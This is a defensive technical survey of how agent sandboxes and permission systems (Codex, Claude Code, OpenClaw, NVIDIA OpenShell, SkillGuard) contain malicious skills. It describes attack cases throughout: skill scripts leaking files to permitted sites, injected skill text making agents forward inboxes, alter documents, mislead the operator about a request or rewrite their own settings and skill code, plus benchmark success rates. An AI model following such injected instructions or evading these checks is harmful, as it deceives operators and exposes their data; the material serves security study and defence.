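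He is right that the sandbox should come first. A reviewing model works best as an addition to the sandbox, where it is useful for deciding on exceptions. Those decisions require weighing the user's intention, which a tired person does badly.

### A skill with one folder and one site

Suppose a skill's script keeps a table of exchange rates up to date. It downloads the rates from one site and saves them in a project folder, so it needs network access only to that site and write access only to that folder.

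In Codex, the operator can create a permission profile with exactly those rights and close the temporary folders. In Claude Code, the operator can turn on the sandbox, permit only that site, and set Claude Code to refuse other sites instead of asking about them. The operator should also disable the second attempt outside the sandbox and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, though the temporary folder stays writable.

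These settings apply to all the session's commands, not to a single skill. If the operator also loads a skill that sends mail through another site, the exchange-rate script can reach that site too. The sandbox reduces operator privilege for the whole session, but it doesn't give each skill its own privileges.

Now suppose the skill is malicious:

| What the skill tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Its script changes files in the operator's home folder | Blocked |
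| Its script sends data to an unlisted server | Blocked in ordinary cases |
| Its script changes the agent's own settings | Blocked |
| Its script deletes or falsifies project files | Possible |
| Its script sends readable files to the permitted site | Possible if the site accepts uploads |
| Its script misuses the operator's account at the permitted site | Possible if it can use the login |
| Its script puts harmful code in the project for someone to run later | Possible for most files |
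| Its text has the agent give the operator bad instructions | Possible |

The protections in the first three rows are valuable because they hold even if a skill has completely persuaded the agent and nobody has read the script. The second has an exception. Claude Code's network filter relies on the site name a program gives and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to reach an unlisted server. Organisations that need a stronger guarantee can use their own filter that inspects the traffic.

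The skill can still damage the project because its job requires it to write there. The script could delete the table or, worse, enter slightly wrong rates that nobody notices. Since Codex makes the project's Git history read-only, the operator can recover any version saved before the damage. Claude Code leaves most of the history writable, so a copy on another machine is the safer backup.

How much the script can leak depends on which files it can read. The operator in this example has kept the default reading rules, so with either product the script could read private documents elsewhere on the disk and send them to the permitted site. The owner of a site that only publishes exchange rates might never look at what arrives, but if the skill's author runs the site, the author receives the documents. A site that hosts many people's content, such as GitHub in Anthropic's example, is also risky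 because a script allowed to reach the operator's account there can also reach a stranger's.

Restricting reads to the project removes most of this risk, but the project's own files can still leak. According to a finding published in September 2026, a skill in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send out data that the agent was allowed to read. To stop this kind of leak without closing the connection, a safeguard would have to track where the data came from.

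Passwords and access keys are easier to protect than documents, because a script can use them without seeing them. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder instead of a real key. When the command contacts an approved site, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder in the request with the real key. A malicious script then can't read the key or use it elsewhere, but it can still use the account at the approved site. The cloud version of Codex is stricter. It makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

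### Files that leave the sandbox

The kernel restricts a sandboxed process, but not how the files it wrote are used later outside the sandbox. If a skill's script changes a project's build instructions, the change may have no effect until the operator builds the project in an ordinary terminal, where the instructions run with full access.

Research published in July 2026 found that programs outside a sandbox had later trusted files written inside it. For this reason, OpenAI tells operators to treat changes to scripts, build steps and shell startup files as sensitive. Anthropic blocks changes to a fixed list of files that other programs load automatically. Such a list can cover the well-known cases, but a software project consists largely of files that somebody will eventually run, and an agent that couldn't change any of them would be useless for programming.

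The same problem affects exceptions to the sandbox. If an operator lets a script in the project folder run outside the sandbox, the agent can edit the script and then run it with full access. Anthropic warns about this and suggests a prompt before each run, but the operator would then have to read the script every time. Keeping the script in a folder that the agent can't change is more reliable.

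For the rest of the project, operators can run builds and tests inside the sandbox too, and review changed files before using them elsewhere. This protects only the people who do it, because a colleague who later downloads the project may run the same files without a sandbox.

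## OpenClaw in its own container and in NVIDIA OpenShell

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code confine the commands an agent runs, while the agent's own process stays outside. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which uses the container software Docker, works in much the same way. NemoClaw, a package from the chipmaker NVIDIA, instead puts all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell. The difference matters because a skill can lead the agent to use its built-in tools as well as to run the skill's own scripts.

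### What the Docker container holds

A container gives programs their own files and network connection, but they still share the host's kernel. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the Docker sandbox is off by default. When an operator turns it on, shell commands and the agent's tools for reading and editing files run in a container. This improves on Claude Code, where the file tools follow separate rules. OpenClaw's gateway always stays on the host.

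Operators can choose which conversations to confine. The `non-main` mode runs group chats and channel conversations in containers but leaves the agent's main session on the host. That may be enough if the operator is worried only about messages from outsiders. It doesn't confine a malicious skill that the operator uses in the main session, so anyone who installs strangers' skills needs the `all` mode.

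With `all`, the container by default has no network connection, read-only system files, and its own workspace instead of the operator's files. It also doesn't inherit the host's environment settings, which often contain access keys. OpenClaw copies eligible skills into the workspace, along with any files that people send to the agent.

These defaults suit the PDF skill. The operator can send the tax form as an attachment, and the script can list its fields without access to anything else, provided the container has the software the script needs. A malicious script could still read the form, but it couldn't find the operator's passwords or contact a server directly. It could, however, put the form's contents in its output, which goes back to the agent, and the agent is outside the container and can send messages.

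### Settings that open the container

Other skills need more than this, so the operator has to weaken the container to use them. OpenClaw can share the agent's real workspace with the container, either read-only or with permission to change it. The operator can also share other host folders. A script in the container can then read the shared files, and damage them if it has permission to change them.

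Some skills need Node, a program for running JavaScript, which the default container lacks. The operator can build a custom container that includes Node, or have OpenClaw install it when the container is created. The second option requires network access, writable system files and the container's administrator account, so an operator who chooses it gives up several of the default protections.

Access keys cause a similar problem. If a skill needs a key for an online service, the operator can put it in the container's environment settings, where a script belonging to another skill in the same container can read it too. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) assumes that hostile text can still manipulate a sandboxed agent, so it advises people to keep sensitive credentials and private files out of the sandbox. This is good advice for private files,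 but a skill that works with an online account usually needs some form of access to that account.

The `tools.elevated` setting lets chosen commands run outside the container, either on the gateway's machine or on a paired device. The container doesn't restrict those commands, so the operator must again rely on OpenClaw's exec policy.

### The container advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues count 39 container advisories, up from 17 in February. Two were critical and 14 were high severity. The one they examine most closely did not involve a flaw in Docker.

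OpenClaw creates a container by giving Docker a set of options, including which host folders to share and which network to use. Before the February repair, it took these options from its own configuration and passed them on unchecked, on the assumption that the operator had written them. But they could also have come from a malicious plugin, a person who had tampered with the configuration file, or an agent session that could change its own settings. The agent session was a real concern because the guard on the agent's configuration tool did not protect the sandbox policy until April.

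The most dangerous option shared Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker instructions, with the container. A process in the container could use the socket to start a second container with access to the host's whole disk. Other options put the container on the host's network or switched off some of the kernel's restrictions, and Docker applied all of these options as OpenClaw specified.

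The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. It included a new 208-line module that checks the options before Docker receives them. The module rejects a list of sensitive host folders and any parent folder that would expose one of them. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the sandbox's isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults, and that OpenClaw had done nothing to enforce it. They are right about this flaw, since nothing checked for bad settings before Docker applied them. But they don't show how many of the other 38 advisories had the same cause. One of those was for a missing password check, which let anyone who could reach the sandbox over the network view and control its screen.

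A list of forbidden folders protects only the folders someone thought to include. By July, OpenClaw had added common places for storing credentials to its list and, more usefully, had started refusing any shared folder outside the agent's permitted workspaces. An operator must use a setting whose name begins with "dangerously" to make an exception. OpenClaw had made the same change to the agent's configuration tool in April.

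### Putting the whole agent in OpenShell

NVIDIA released OpenShell, a general-purpose sandbox for agents, in March 2026. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes NemoClaw as a ready-made setup for running OpenClaw in OpenShell. NemoClaw consists of a command-line program on the host, a plugin that runs beside OpenClaw in the sandbox, and a blueprint that sets the sandbox's contents and rules. OpenShell and NemoClaw were still in early preview in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw*.

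OpenClaw can also use OpenShell instead of Docker. Only the agent's tools then run in OpenShell, while OpenClaw's gateway stays on the host. This setup uses OpenShell, as NemoClaw does, but its basic layout is the same as the Docker sandbox's.

NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* divides the protections into four layers, and a later version adds a fifth for logging in to the gateway. The details of the original four are in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*:

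| Layer | OpenShell's default | Can the operator change it while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | System folders read-only, working folders writable, other folders closed | No |
| Processes | An account without administrator rights, and a ban on dangerous system calls | No |
| Network | Every site closed unless a rule permits it | Yes |
| Model calls | A proxy forwards them and adds the access key | Yes |

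The file and process rules use Landlock and seccomp, the same Linux mechanisms that Codex can use. To change which folders are open, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create another. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from opening another folder mid-task at the agent's request. Some process rules cannot be changed at all, and OpenShell does not allow the agent to run as an administrator.

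The operator writes the policy in a text file. NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file* suggests that a company's security team review changes to the policy the way programmers review code. That would catch some of the careless settings that undermined OpenClaw's containers, although an approval during a session changes the running policy without that review.

### Network rules for each program

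A network rule specifies a site, a port and the programs that may connect to it. All traffic from the sandbox goes to a proxy, which forwards permitted connections and blocks the rest. The proxy uses the kernel to identify the program that opened each connection, so a program can't gain access just by using another's name. When a program first connects, the proxy stores a fingerprint of its file and blocks further connections if the file changes. In an example from NVIDIA, a package installer can reach the Python package index and a coding agent can reach GitHub, but neither can reach the other's site.

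When a program tries to reach an unlisted site, the proxy blocks the connection and OpenShell shows the operator a request. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the site to the running sandbox's policy. The permission survives restarts and lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. If the assistant is always on, an approval that seems to cover one download may therefore last for months.

The proxy can be more specific than this. It decrypts most web traffic, which Claude Code's filter doesn't do by default, and it can check what each request does. An operator can let a program download from a site but not upload to it, or restrict it to certain pages. (A download request can carry private data in its address, so a strict rule has to cover the address too.)

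Two of OpenShell's defaults make these rules weaker than they look. The proxy checks individual requests only for sites where the operator has turned inspection on. Even then, the default setting, `audit`, records a forbidden request and lets it through. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit` to find out what the agent normally does, then switching to `enforce`. That is a reasonable way to write rules, but if the operator forgets to switch, the proxy will log a leak without blocking it.

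The file rules have a similar weakness. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, or OpenShell can't open a folder named in the policy, the sandbox by default starts without those restrictions and logs a serious warning. The `hard_requirement` setting stops it from starting in either case. Operators who depend on the sandbox should use this setting, as with the equivalent one in Claude Code.

### Access keys and model calls

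OpenClaw constantly calls a language model, and normally needs an access key to do so. In OpenShell, it sends these calls to a local address that exists only in the sandbox. The proxy forwards them to the model's provider, and OpenShell adds the key on the host's side. Neither the agent nor a skill's script ever has the key, so neither can steal it. OpenShell can protect keys for other services with placeholders, as Claude Code does.

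The protection depends on closing the direct route to the provider. If a network rule also permits the provider's own site, a script can contact it with a key from somewhere else and send data to an account that the operator doesn't control. NVIDIA tells operators not to add such sites. Yet in April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* listed Anthropic's model service and NVIDIA's own among the default sites, along with GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can open an account. Operators should check this list before they install a skill, because programs allowed to use a listed site can contact it without triggering an approval request.

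OpenShell doesn't examine the meaning of messages between the agent and the model. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) describes a smaller home-made sandbox whose proxy scans those messages for prompt injection, and says this scanning is the only respect in which OpenShell is behind. Scanning is a form of prevention, so its absence doesn't weaken OpenShell's limits on files and connections.

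### A request to an unapproved site

Suppose the exchange-rate skill from the previous section is malicious. Its script downloads rates from an approved site, then tries to send a project file to a site the operator has never heard of.

If OpenClaw's Docker container has no network, both connections fail and the skill is useless. The operator therefore connects the container to a network. OpenClaw's setting selects a network but doesn't list permitted sites, so the script can also reach the unknown site unless the operator adds a separate filter. Nobody gets an approval request, because the exec policy checks commands and the connection happens inside a running script.

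Suppose the operator keeps the container offline and the skill's text asks the agent itself to contact the site. OpenClaw's documentation lists commands and file operations among the tools that run in the container, but Suwansathit and colleagues describe web fetches as running in the agent's process, which is on the host. Keeping the container offline probably doesn't stop such a fetch, so an operator who wants to prevent it should also disable the web tool. The skill might also ask the agent to run a command outside the container, which OpenClaw allows if the operator has enabled `tools.elevated`.

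In NemoClaw, the script's connection reaches the proxy, which has no rule for the unknown site and blocks the connection. The operator sees a request to approve the site. The same happens if the agent uses its web tool instead, because OpenClaw is also in the sandbox and can reach the network only through the proxy. Running the command on OpenClaw's "host" doesn't avoid the block either, because that "host" is the inside of the sandbox.

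The operator is then the weak point. Following the skill's instructions, the agent might have already told the operator that the rates come from two sites and that a request for the second is normal. Research on compromised agents suggests that people who trust the agent may well approve the request. Still, the request gives the operator a chance to stop the leak, which the Docker setup with an open network doesn't offer.

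### A policy the agent can't edit

OpenClaw's Docker sandbox only partly meets Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. Docker and the kernel enforce the container's limits, but the part of OpenClaw that runs the model's reasoning loop also manages the containers. It sets Docker's options and decides which commands may run outside the container. An error in that part of OpenClaw, or a setting the agent can change, may remove the limits without anyone breaking out of a container.

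In OpenShell, a separate supervisor process sets the limits before it starts OpenClaw, and OpenClaw cannot lift them afterwards. The kernel also prevents the agent from reading or altering another process's memory. Even if an agent in NemoClaw were persuaded to turn off all of OpenClaw's approval prompts and rewrite its allowlist, the proxy would still refuse the unknown site. The main gain from moving the policy outside the agent's process is that errors in OpenClaw's own configuration matter much less.

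NVIDIA's pages differ on where the proxy runs, with one placing it at the gateway and another inside the sandbox. In both descriptions, it is a separate process from the agent, which meets the requirement.

OpenShell also does well on the requirement that every access go through the check. Many programs have a proxy setting that a hostile script can ignore, but in OpenShell the script still can't bypass the proxy, because the sandbox's private network leads only there. OpenShell checks every connection this way, but it checks every request within a connection only if the operator turns on inspection.

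OpenShell falls short of Anderson's remaining requirement, that the check be small enough to verify. Besides the Linux kernel, an operator has to trust a proxy that decrypts traffic, interprets several web protocols and handles keys. Each feature makes the rules more precise but adds code that could contain mistakes.

NVIDIA disclosed several such errors on 25 August 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) gives the same rating to a flaw in the interface that creates sandboxes. Both flaws affected versions up to 0.0.33. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker bypass the rules about which pages on a site a program may use. A less serious flaw affected the proxy for model calls.

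The flaws in the creation interface and in OpenClaw's configuration tool both came from incomplete lists of forbidden inputs. Bad configuration remains a danger when enforcement moves out of the agent, because some program still has to turn a request for a sandbox into a set of limits. But fewer people and programs can supply a bad setting, provided the agent can't reach the interface.

### What outsiders have assessed

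No independent team appears to have published a measured test of NemoClaw against malicious skills. The documentation describes what the product should block, but there is no attack success rate to compare with the rates for an ordinary OpenClaw installation or OpenClaw in Docker. Winninger thinks OpenShell is probably a much better sandbox than the home-made one but leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

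Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, assessed NemoClaw on paper. They ask whether a defence guarantees four things:

- **Tool integrity:** a skill or tool does only what it declares.
- **Instruction integrity:** every action comes from an instruction by an authenticated user.
- **Data flow integrity:** sensitive data goes only where it is allowed to go.
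- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant hostile text doesn't change the agent's decisions.

They give NemoClaw partial credit for tool integrity and none for the rest. A sandbox can't prevent hidden actions that its permissions allow, such as the exchange-rate script entering false rates.

NemoClaw's grade for data flow seems slightly harsh, because its network rules limit where data can go, even though it doesn't track where data came from. Qu and colleagues give IronClaw, another hardened system for agents, partial credit on this point, partly because its policy rules can restrict some unsafe flows. They are still right on the larger point that a sandbox can work perfectly while an agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong reason.

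### One set of rights for every skill

NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* presents the separate policy for each sandbox as a form of least privilege. That is true for agents, but skills have no policies of their own, as in Codex and Claude Code. An exchange-rate skill and a mail skill in the same sandbox therefore share all the rights that either needs.

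Rules for individual programs narrow this a little, for example by giving a mail program but not Python access to the mail service. But if both skills use Python scripts, a rule that permits Python permits both. The proxy also examines the command lines of interpreters such as Python, so an operator might be able to write a rule for one script. The two skills would still have the same file access, though, and the rule wouldn't restrict connections the agent makes because of a skill's text. The agent makes those with its own tools, so the proxy identifies only OpenClaw as the program connecting.

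With the Docker sandbox's default settings, a skill's script can't read OpenClaw's own files, because they are on the host. In NemoClaw, OpenClaw and the scripts share a sandbox, and OpenShell's file rules apply to the whole sandbox. A script may therefore be able to read whatever OpenClaw needs to read, possibly including its chat history, unless NemoClaw or the operator adds another barrier inside the sandbox.

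Operators can use either product to divide skills into groups. OpenClaw can give each agent its own container, and OpenShell can run several sandboxes with different policies. An operator could put the mail skill in one and the exchange-rate skill in another, so that a malicious rates script could not access the mail. But if someone asks for the latest rates by mail, data has to pass from one sandbox to the other, and neither sandbox's policy checks whether the message contains only exchange rates.

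## SkillGuard: permissions declared for each skill

An exchange-rate skill and a mail skill in the same OpenShell sandbox share every permission that either needs. To give each skill its own permissions, an operator first needs a record of what the skill is supposed to use. A skill's author could list its tools in the `allowed-tools` field of the published Agent Skills format, but the field is experimental and support for it varies between agents.

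### Why approval in advance isn't a limit

The field only removes permission prompts for the tools it names, and the agent can still call all the others. An author can't use it to restrict a skill, because even an empty list leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

In Claude Code, the approval lasts until the operator sends the next message, though the skill's instructions stay in the agent's context after that. Anthropic warns that a skill can use the field to give itself broad access, and that Claude Code honours the field even during an unattended run in a folder the operator has never marked as trusted. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore the lists in its users' personal and project skills, which seems wise wherever people load skills from shared projects. Claude Code also has a `disallowed-tools` field, which does remove tools until the next message. But the skill's author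 fills in that field too, and a malicious author would leave it blank.

A single entry can cover far more than the skill needs. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the documentation for Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent. The skill converts images with one script, and its author can pre-approve the shell so that the script runs without a prompt, but that also approves other shell commands. Pandey and colleagues found that 39% of the listings that used the field named tools their packages didn't appear to need. Unneeded entries are the errors that matter most for security because each one removes a prompt, whereas an omission misleads a reviewer but keeps the prompt in place.

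The format also has no term for reading passwords or access keys. An author can mention such a need in the free-text `compatibility` field, but software can't check a package against what is written there.

### Declared needs and granted rights

Xia and colleagues reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers and identified ten design patterns for handling skills. One pattern separates what a skill needs from what it may do. The skill's author can declare its needs, but the agent's software decides whether to allow each action, block it or refer it to a person. It applies the operator's rules and any limits set by the project or platform.

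Keeping the rights outside the skill makes sense because the same document skill may run on a student's laptop and at a law firm, and its author knows nothing about the files on either machine. The operator can also withdraw a right without editing the skill. However, somebody has to keep the skill and the operator's rules consistent, since an update to the skill may need a right that the rules don't include.

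Existing products provide only part of this. Claude Code lets an operator choose the tools for a subagent (a helper agent with its own instructions) separately from the skills it loads. Codex has a policy on when a skill may load, but the policy doesn't limit what the skill leads the agent to do afterwards.

### How SkillGuard makes a decision

SkillGuard, published in June 2026, is a research prototype from the Australian National University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its developers borrowed the idea of a manifest from Android, where each app comes with a list of the permissions it requests.

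A SkillGuard manifest is a file of permission entries. Each entry names a kind of action, such as reading a file or sending data to a website, and gives it one of three effects: `allow`, `confirm` or `deny`. An entry can also set conditions, such as requiring the file to be in the agent's workspace. Because the entries name kinds of action rather than a particular product's tools, the same manifest can work in several agents.

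The permissions fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, the network, running programs, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own surroundings, such as its tools and helper agents. The secrets group covers what `allowed-tools` leaves out. Each permission also has a protection level. Fetching a web page is "normal", for instance, while sending data to one is "dangerous".

The prototype runs as a set of hooks, as OATS does, and works in four steps:

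1. When a session starts, SkillGuard loads the operator's default permissions.
2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries in that skill's manifest to the session's list.
3. Before each tool call, a hook works out which permission the call needs and looks for an entry whose conditions fit.
4. If it finds one, the entry's effect determines whether the call runs, waits for the operator or fails.

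*SkillGuard* gives two different accounts of what happens when an action has no matching entry, which is the important case. In the description of access control, the operator decides. In the description of enforcement, and in the tests, SkillGuard blocks the action. Refusing by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975, is much safer.

When an entry's effect is `confirm`, the operator can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. A session approval keeps the conditions of the original entry, so permission to write in the workspace can't become permission to write anywhere. OpenClaw's "always allow" lacked this protection when it saved a permission for all of BusyBox after the operator approved a single command.

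Shell commands need an extra check because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. If the session's list permits shell commands at all, SkillGuard has a second model, which can't change anything, read the command and any workspace scripts it refers to. The model lists the permissions the command will need, and SkillGuard checks each one against the session's list. If the analysis fails, the command doesn't run.

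Unlike an exec policy, SkillGuard would have a second model read the PDF skill's script before it runs and predict what it will do. SkillGuard would then compare that prediction with a statement of what the skill needs. The prediction may be wrong, because the skill's author may have written the text to mislead the model, and the model can't read code that the script downloads later. SkillGuard acts before a tool call and doesn't limit the process that follows, so if the model misses something, the script can do it with the operator's full rights. An operator would still need a sandbox to limit what the script can do.

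SkillGuard partly addresses one problem with OATS, which is that an agent could remove the OATS hook by editing a configuration file. SkillGuard's vocabulary includes permissions for installing a hook and for changing the agent's own policy, so an agent shouldn't be able to do either through an ordinary tool call unless a manifest or the operator has granted it. A script might still do either if the second model misread it.

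A more basic limitation is that SkillGuard applies permissions to the whole session. Each skill has its own manifest, but if the agent has loaded both the mail skill and the exchange-rate skill, SkillGuard checks each call against their combined entries. The published design describes no way to determine which skill led to a call, so the exchange-rate skill could presumably use the network permission that the mail skill declared.

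### A document skill and two requests

The developers illustrate the system with a skill for editing Word documents. The agent unpacks the document, edits it with a short Python script and packs it up again. The skill's manifest permits reading files. Suppose it also permits writing files and running Python, both within the workspace. It has no entry for sending data to the web, because editing a document doesn't require that.

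The agent first asks to read the skill's guide to the Word file format. SkillGuard matches the call to the entry for reading files and allows it.

Suppose the operator has a tampered copy of the skill, with an extra step that supposedly backs up the finished document. The agent accepts the step and asks to run the backup script. The command passes the general check for shell commands, so the second model reads the script and finds that it sends the document to an outside server. That requires a permission the manifest doesn't include, so SkillGuard refuses to run the script. The refusal doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything wrong, which it failed to do when it accepted the extra step.

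Some companies want a copy of every document on a central server, so whether this step in the skill is a leak depends on the company using it. An operator at a company that wants the copies would have to add the permission, preferably for that server alone.

### What the tests measured

SkillGuard's headline figure of 99.93% coverage is the share of resource mentions in a sample of skills that fit its permission categories. The developers took 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, a large marketplace, choosing 20 from each of its 63 categories. Two developers marked the passages in which a skill tells the agent to act on a specific resource, such as a file or an online service. They found 1,408 mentions of such resources in 784 skills, and all but one fit an existing SkillGuard category. The other 476 skills contained no explicit instruction of this kind, so they don't count towards the figure. The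 result is good evidence that a manifest can name almost anything a skill openly asks for, but it doesn't measure whether manifests are accurate or whether SkillGuard recognises an action when an agent attempts it.

For attacks, the developers used the benchmark from *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026). It adds harmful instructions to 23 ordinary skills and pairs them with tasks, 202 pairs in all. Some instructions, such as one to delete all the operator's files, are "obvious", meaning that an agent should never follow them. Others, like the backup step, are "contextual", meaning that they are harmful only if the operator hasn't authorised them.

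Schmotz and colleagues also tested whether a written policy would prevent the contextual attacks. Averaged over three models available in early 2026, telling the agent that the action was forbidden lowered the attack success rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, so the agent still broke an explicit rule about a quarter of the time. Contextual attacks also worked more often when the harmful step was in a script (71.8%) than when it was in SKILL.md (53.8%), often because the agent ran the script without checking it. Both results favour a check that runs outside the agent and reads scripts.

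SkillGuard's developers ran 50 contextual and 50 obvious attacks against each of three agents, including Google's Gemini CLI. They also recorded how often the agent finished the legitimate task during the contextual attacks. The table gives each rate without SkillGuard and then with it.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
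|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

These are small models, and newer ones resist many attacks without help, so the absolute rates are already out of date. The relative reduction is more useful for judging containment. With SkillGuard, successful contextual attacks fell from 53 to 31 and successful obvious ones from 55 to 27, so it stopped roughly four in ten of the contextual attacks that would otherwise have worked and half of the obvious ones. That reduction is useful, but it falls far short of the guarantee a reader might expect from the word "permission".

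Codex accounts for about half of the improvement and all of the loss in completed tasks. It completed 40 of 41 legitimate tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it. The developers call this a slight decrease, which understates a rise in failures from one task to nine. For Gemini CLI and Claude Code together, which lost no tasks, successful attacks fell by only a third. The Claude Code totals alone are too close to draw a conclusion from, since they differ by one attack of each kind. Claude Code was also less able to finish complicated jobs, and some attacks may have failed for that reason.

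The tasks were most likely lost because the manifests left out permissions Codex needed. An agent can reach the same result by several routes. Taneja and Weber found, for example, that Claude hardly ever used the exact commands in a skill's documentation. A manifest that covers only the expected route will block the others.

SkillGuard increased the agents' token use by 24.7% on average. Its effect on run time depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Claude Code usually stopped, and its average run fell from 338 to 193 seconds. Codex tended to replan and retry, so its runs went from 190 to 365 seconds. Gemini CLI also retried and took about 42% longer. Refusals of malicious steps affected these times so much that the times are a poor guide to the delay an operator would notice with harmless skills.

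### Attacks that stayed within the manifest

The developers examined the attacks that still worked and found two main types, both of which used only permissions that the manifest had granted.

In one case, an altered mail skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. A mail skill has to send mail, so its manifest included the necessary network permissions. SkillGuard could not distinguish a message the operator wanted to send from one that the skill's text told the agent to send.

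The developers suggest that manifests also restrict which sites a skill can contact. This resembles the site rules in OpenShell and would help with the Word skill if a company allowed backups only to one server. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the mail attack, because the forwarded messages would go through the same mail service as the legitimate ones. A rule for that case would have to restrict recipients, but many operators need to write to new people every day.

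The other type of attack changed the content of the work. An altered Word skill told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document. The agent needs permission to read and write the file for any editing, so no list of permissions can distinguish these changes from ordinary ones. To catch them, a check would have to compare the changes with what the operator asked for. SkillScope takes a step toward this by making permissions depend on the request.

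### Who writes the manifest

Two of SkillGuard's developers wrote the manifests for these tests from the clean version of each skill, so the attackers had no influence over them. The developers read each skill's instructions and could run it to see how it worked. The manifests averaged 7.4 permissions per skill. The tests therefore show how well SkillGuard works when someone tampers with a skill whose required permissions a trustworthy person has already listed.

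Declared permissions offer less protection in a marketplace. If the manifest comes in the same package as the skill, anyone who can alter one can alter the other. A publisher who was malicious from the start would declare that the Word skill needs to send data to the web and give backups as the reason, so the request that SkillGuard refused would then match an entry in the manifest.

Honest publishers will also make mistakes, and enforcement will probably shift those mistakes from declaring too few permissions to declaring too many. Skills currently declare too few more often, because a skill can still use a tool left off its `allowed-tools` list. Under SkillGuard, users would soon complain if a missing permission stopped a skill from working, but few would complain about an extra one. Pandey and colleagues point out that developers of phone apps and browser extensions already tend to ask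 for more permissions than they need.

Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an outside assessor work out a profile from the package itself, tie it to the version examined and sign it, although they haven't built such a system. This could reveal needs that a publisher failed to mention. But somebody would still have to judge whether the package should do everything in its profile. A profile of the tampered Word skill, for example, would list sending data to the web, and somebody would have to decide that a Word skill shouldn't do that.

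A language model could make the decision, but the early evidence isn't encouraging. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and included others that it didn't. The operator is best placed to know what a skill is for, and seven or eight entries are few enough to read, but doing this for dozens of skills is a lot of work.

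A manifest can also go out of date. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that systems such as SkillGuard govern what behaviour is permitted but do not establish whether the code now running is the code that was granted permission. Tying each manifest to one version of the skill, the remedy suggested for OATS's approvals, would work here too.

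### Who answers the prompts

SkillGuard's developers rated about three quarters of the permissions they examined in the marketplace skills as "dangerous" or "system" level. SkillGuard's access rules refer dangerous requests to the operator, so a full deployment could produce many prompts. These prompts may be better than OpenClaw's, since "send data to the web" is easier to understand than a line of shell code, but the developers didn't test them on people.

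In the tests, every request that the manifest covered was approved automatically. The developers therefore call their results a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, reasoning that a real operator would refuse some suspicious requests. That is probably true, but those refusals could add little protection. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and a mail skill's request to send mail doesn't look dangerous.

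The lower bound also assumes that SkillGuard blocks undeclared actions, as it did in the tests. If it asked the operator about them instead, the operator might well approve the Word skill's backup, and more attacks would succeed than in the tests. A reviewing model like the one in Codex could answer some of these prompts, but it would also have to determine whether the backup was legitimate.

### Keeping skill code read-only

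An operator can, without writing any manifests, deny every skill the rights that hardly any skill needs, such as the right to change a skill's own code. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills whose scripts are harmless when published and become harmful only when the agent alters them during a task. A registry scan of the scripts finds nothing, because the harmful code doesn't exist yet.

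To find out whether honest skills need this right, the researchers had an agent run 300 of them and compared each skill's code before and after. Only one skill's code had changed, because the agent had worked around a fault in how a script located a file. The researchers also searched the instructions of 15,067 skills that contain scripts and found 11 that required changes to the code. Eight only needed someone to fill in settings such as account details, and the other three set aside a folder for the user to edit.

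Chen and colleagues therefore used Bubblewrap to make the skill's folder read-only, so that the kernel rejects any attempt to change it. They added a monitor that blocks copying of the skill's code, to stop the agent from altering a copy instead. They tested this on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with an open-weight Qwen model and 12 kinds of harmful behaviour:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
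|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| An instruction telling the agent not to modify skills | 21.4% |
| Read-only folder and copy monitor | 0% |

All 300 harmless skills still completed their tasks, including the one that had previously changed its code. Detectors that looked for malicious instructions did much worse. One missed 85.8% of the malicious skills, and another caught nearly all of them but also flagged 56% of the harmless ones.

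This is an impressive result for a narrow class of attack. The defence doesn't address a script that is harmful as published, or a mail skill that misuses its permission to send mail. The researchers didn't report testing it against attackers who had adapted to it. The copy monitor is probably less reliable than the read-only folder, because the monitor has to recognise copying as it happens, while the folder depends only on the kernel.

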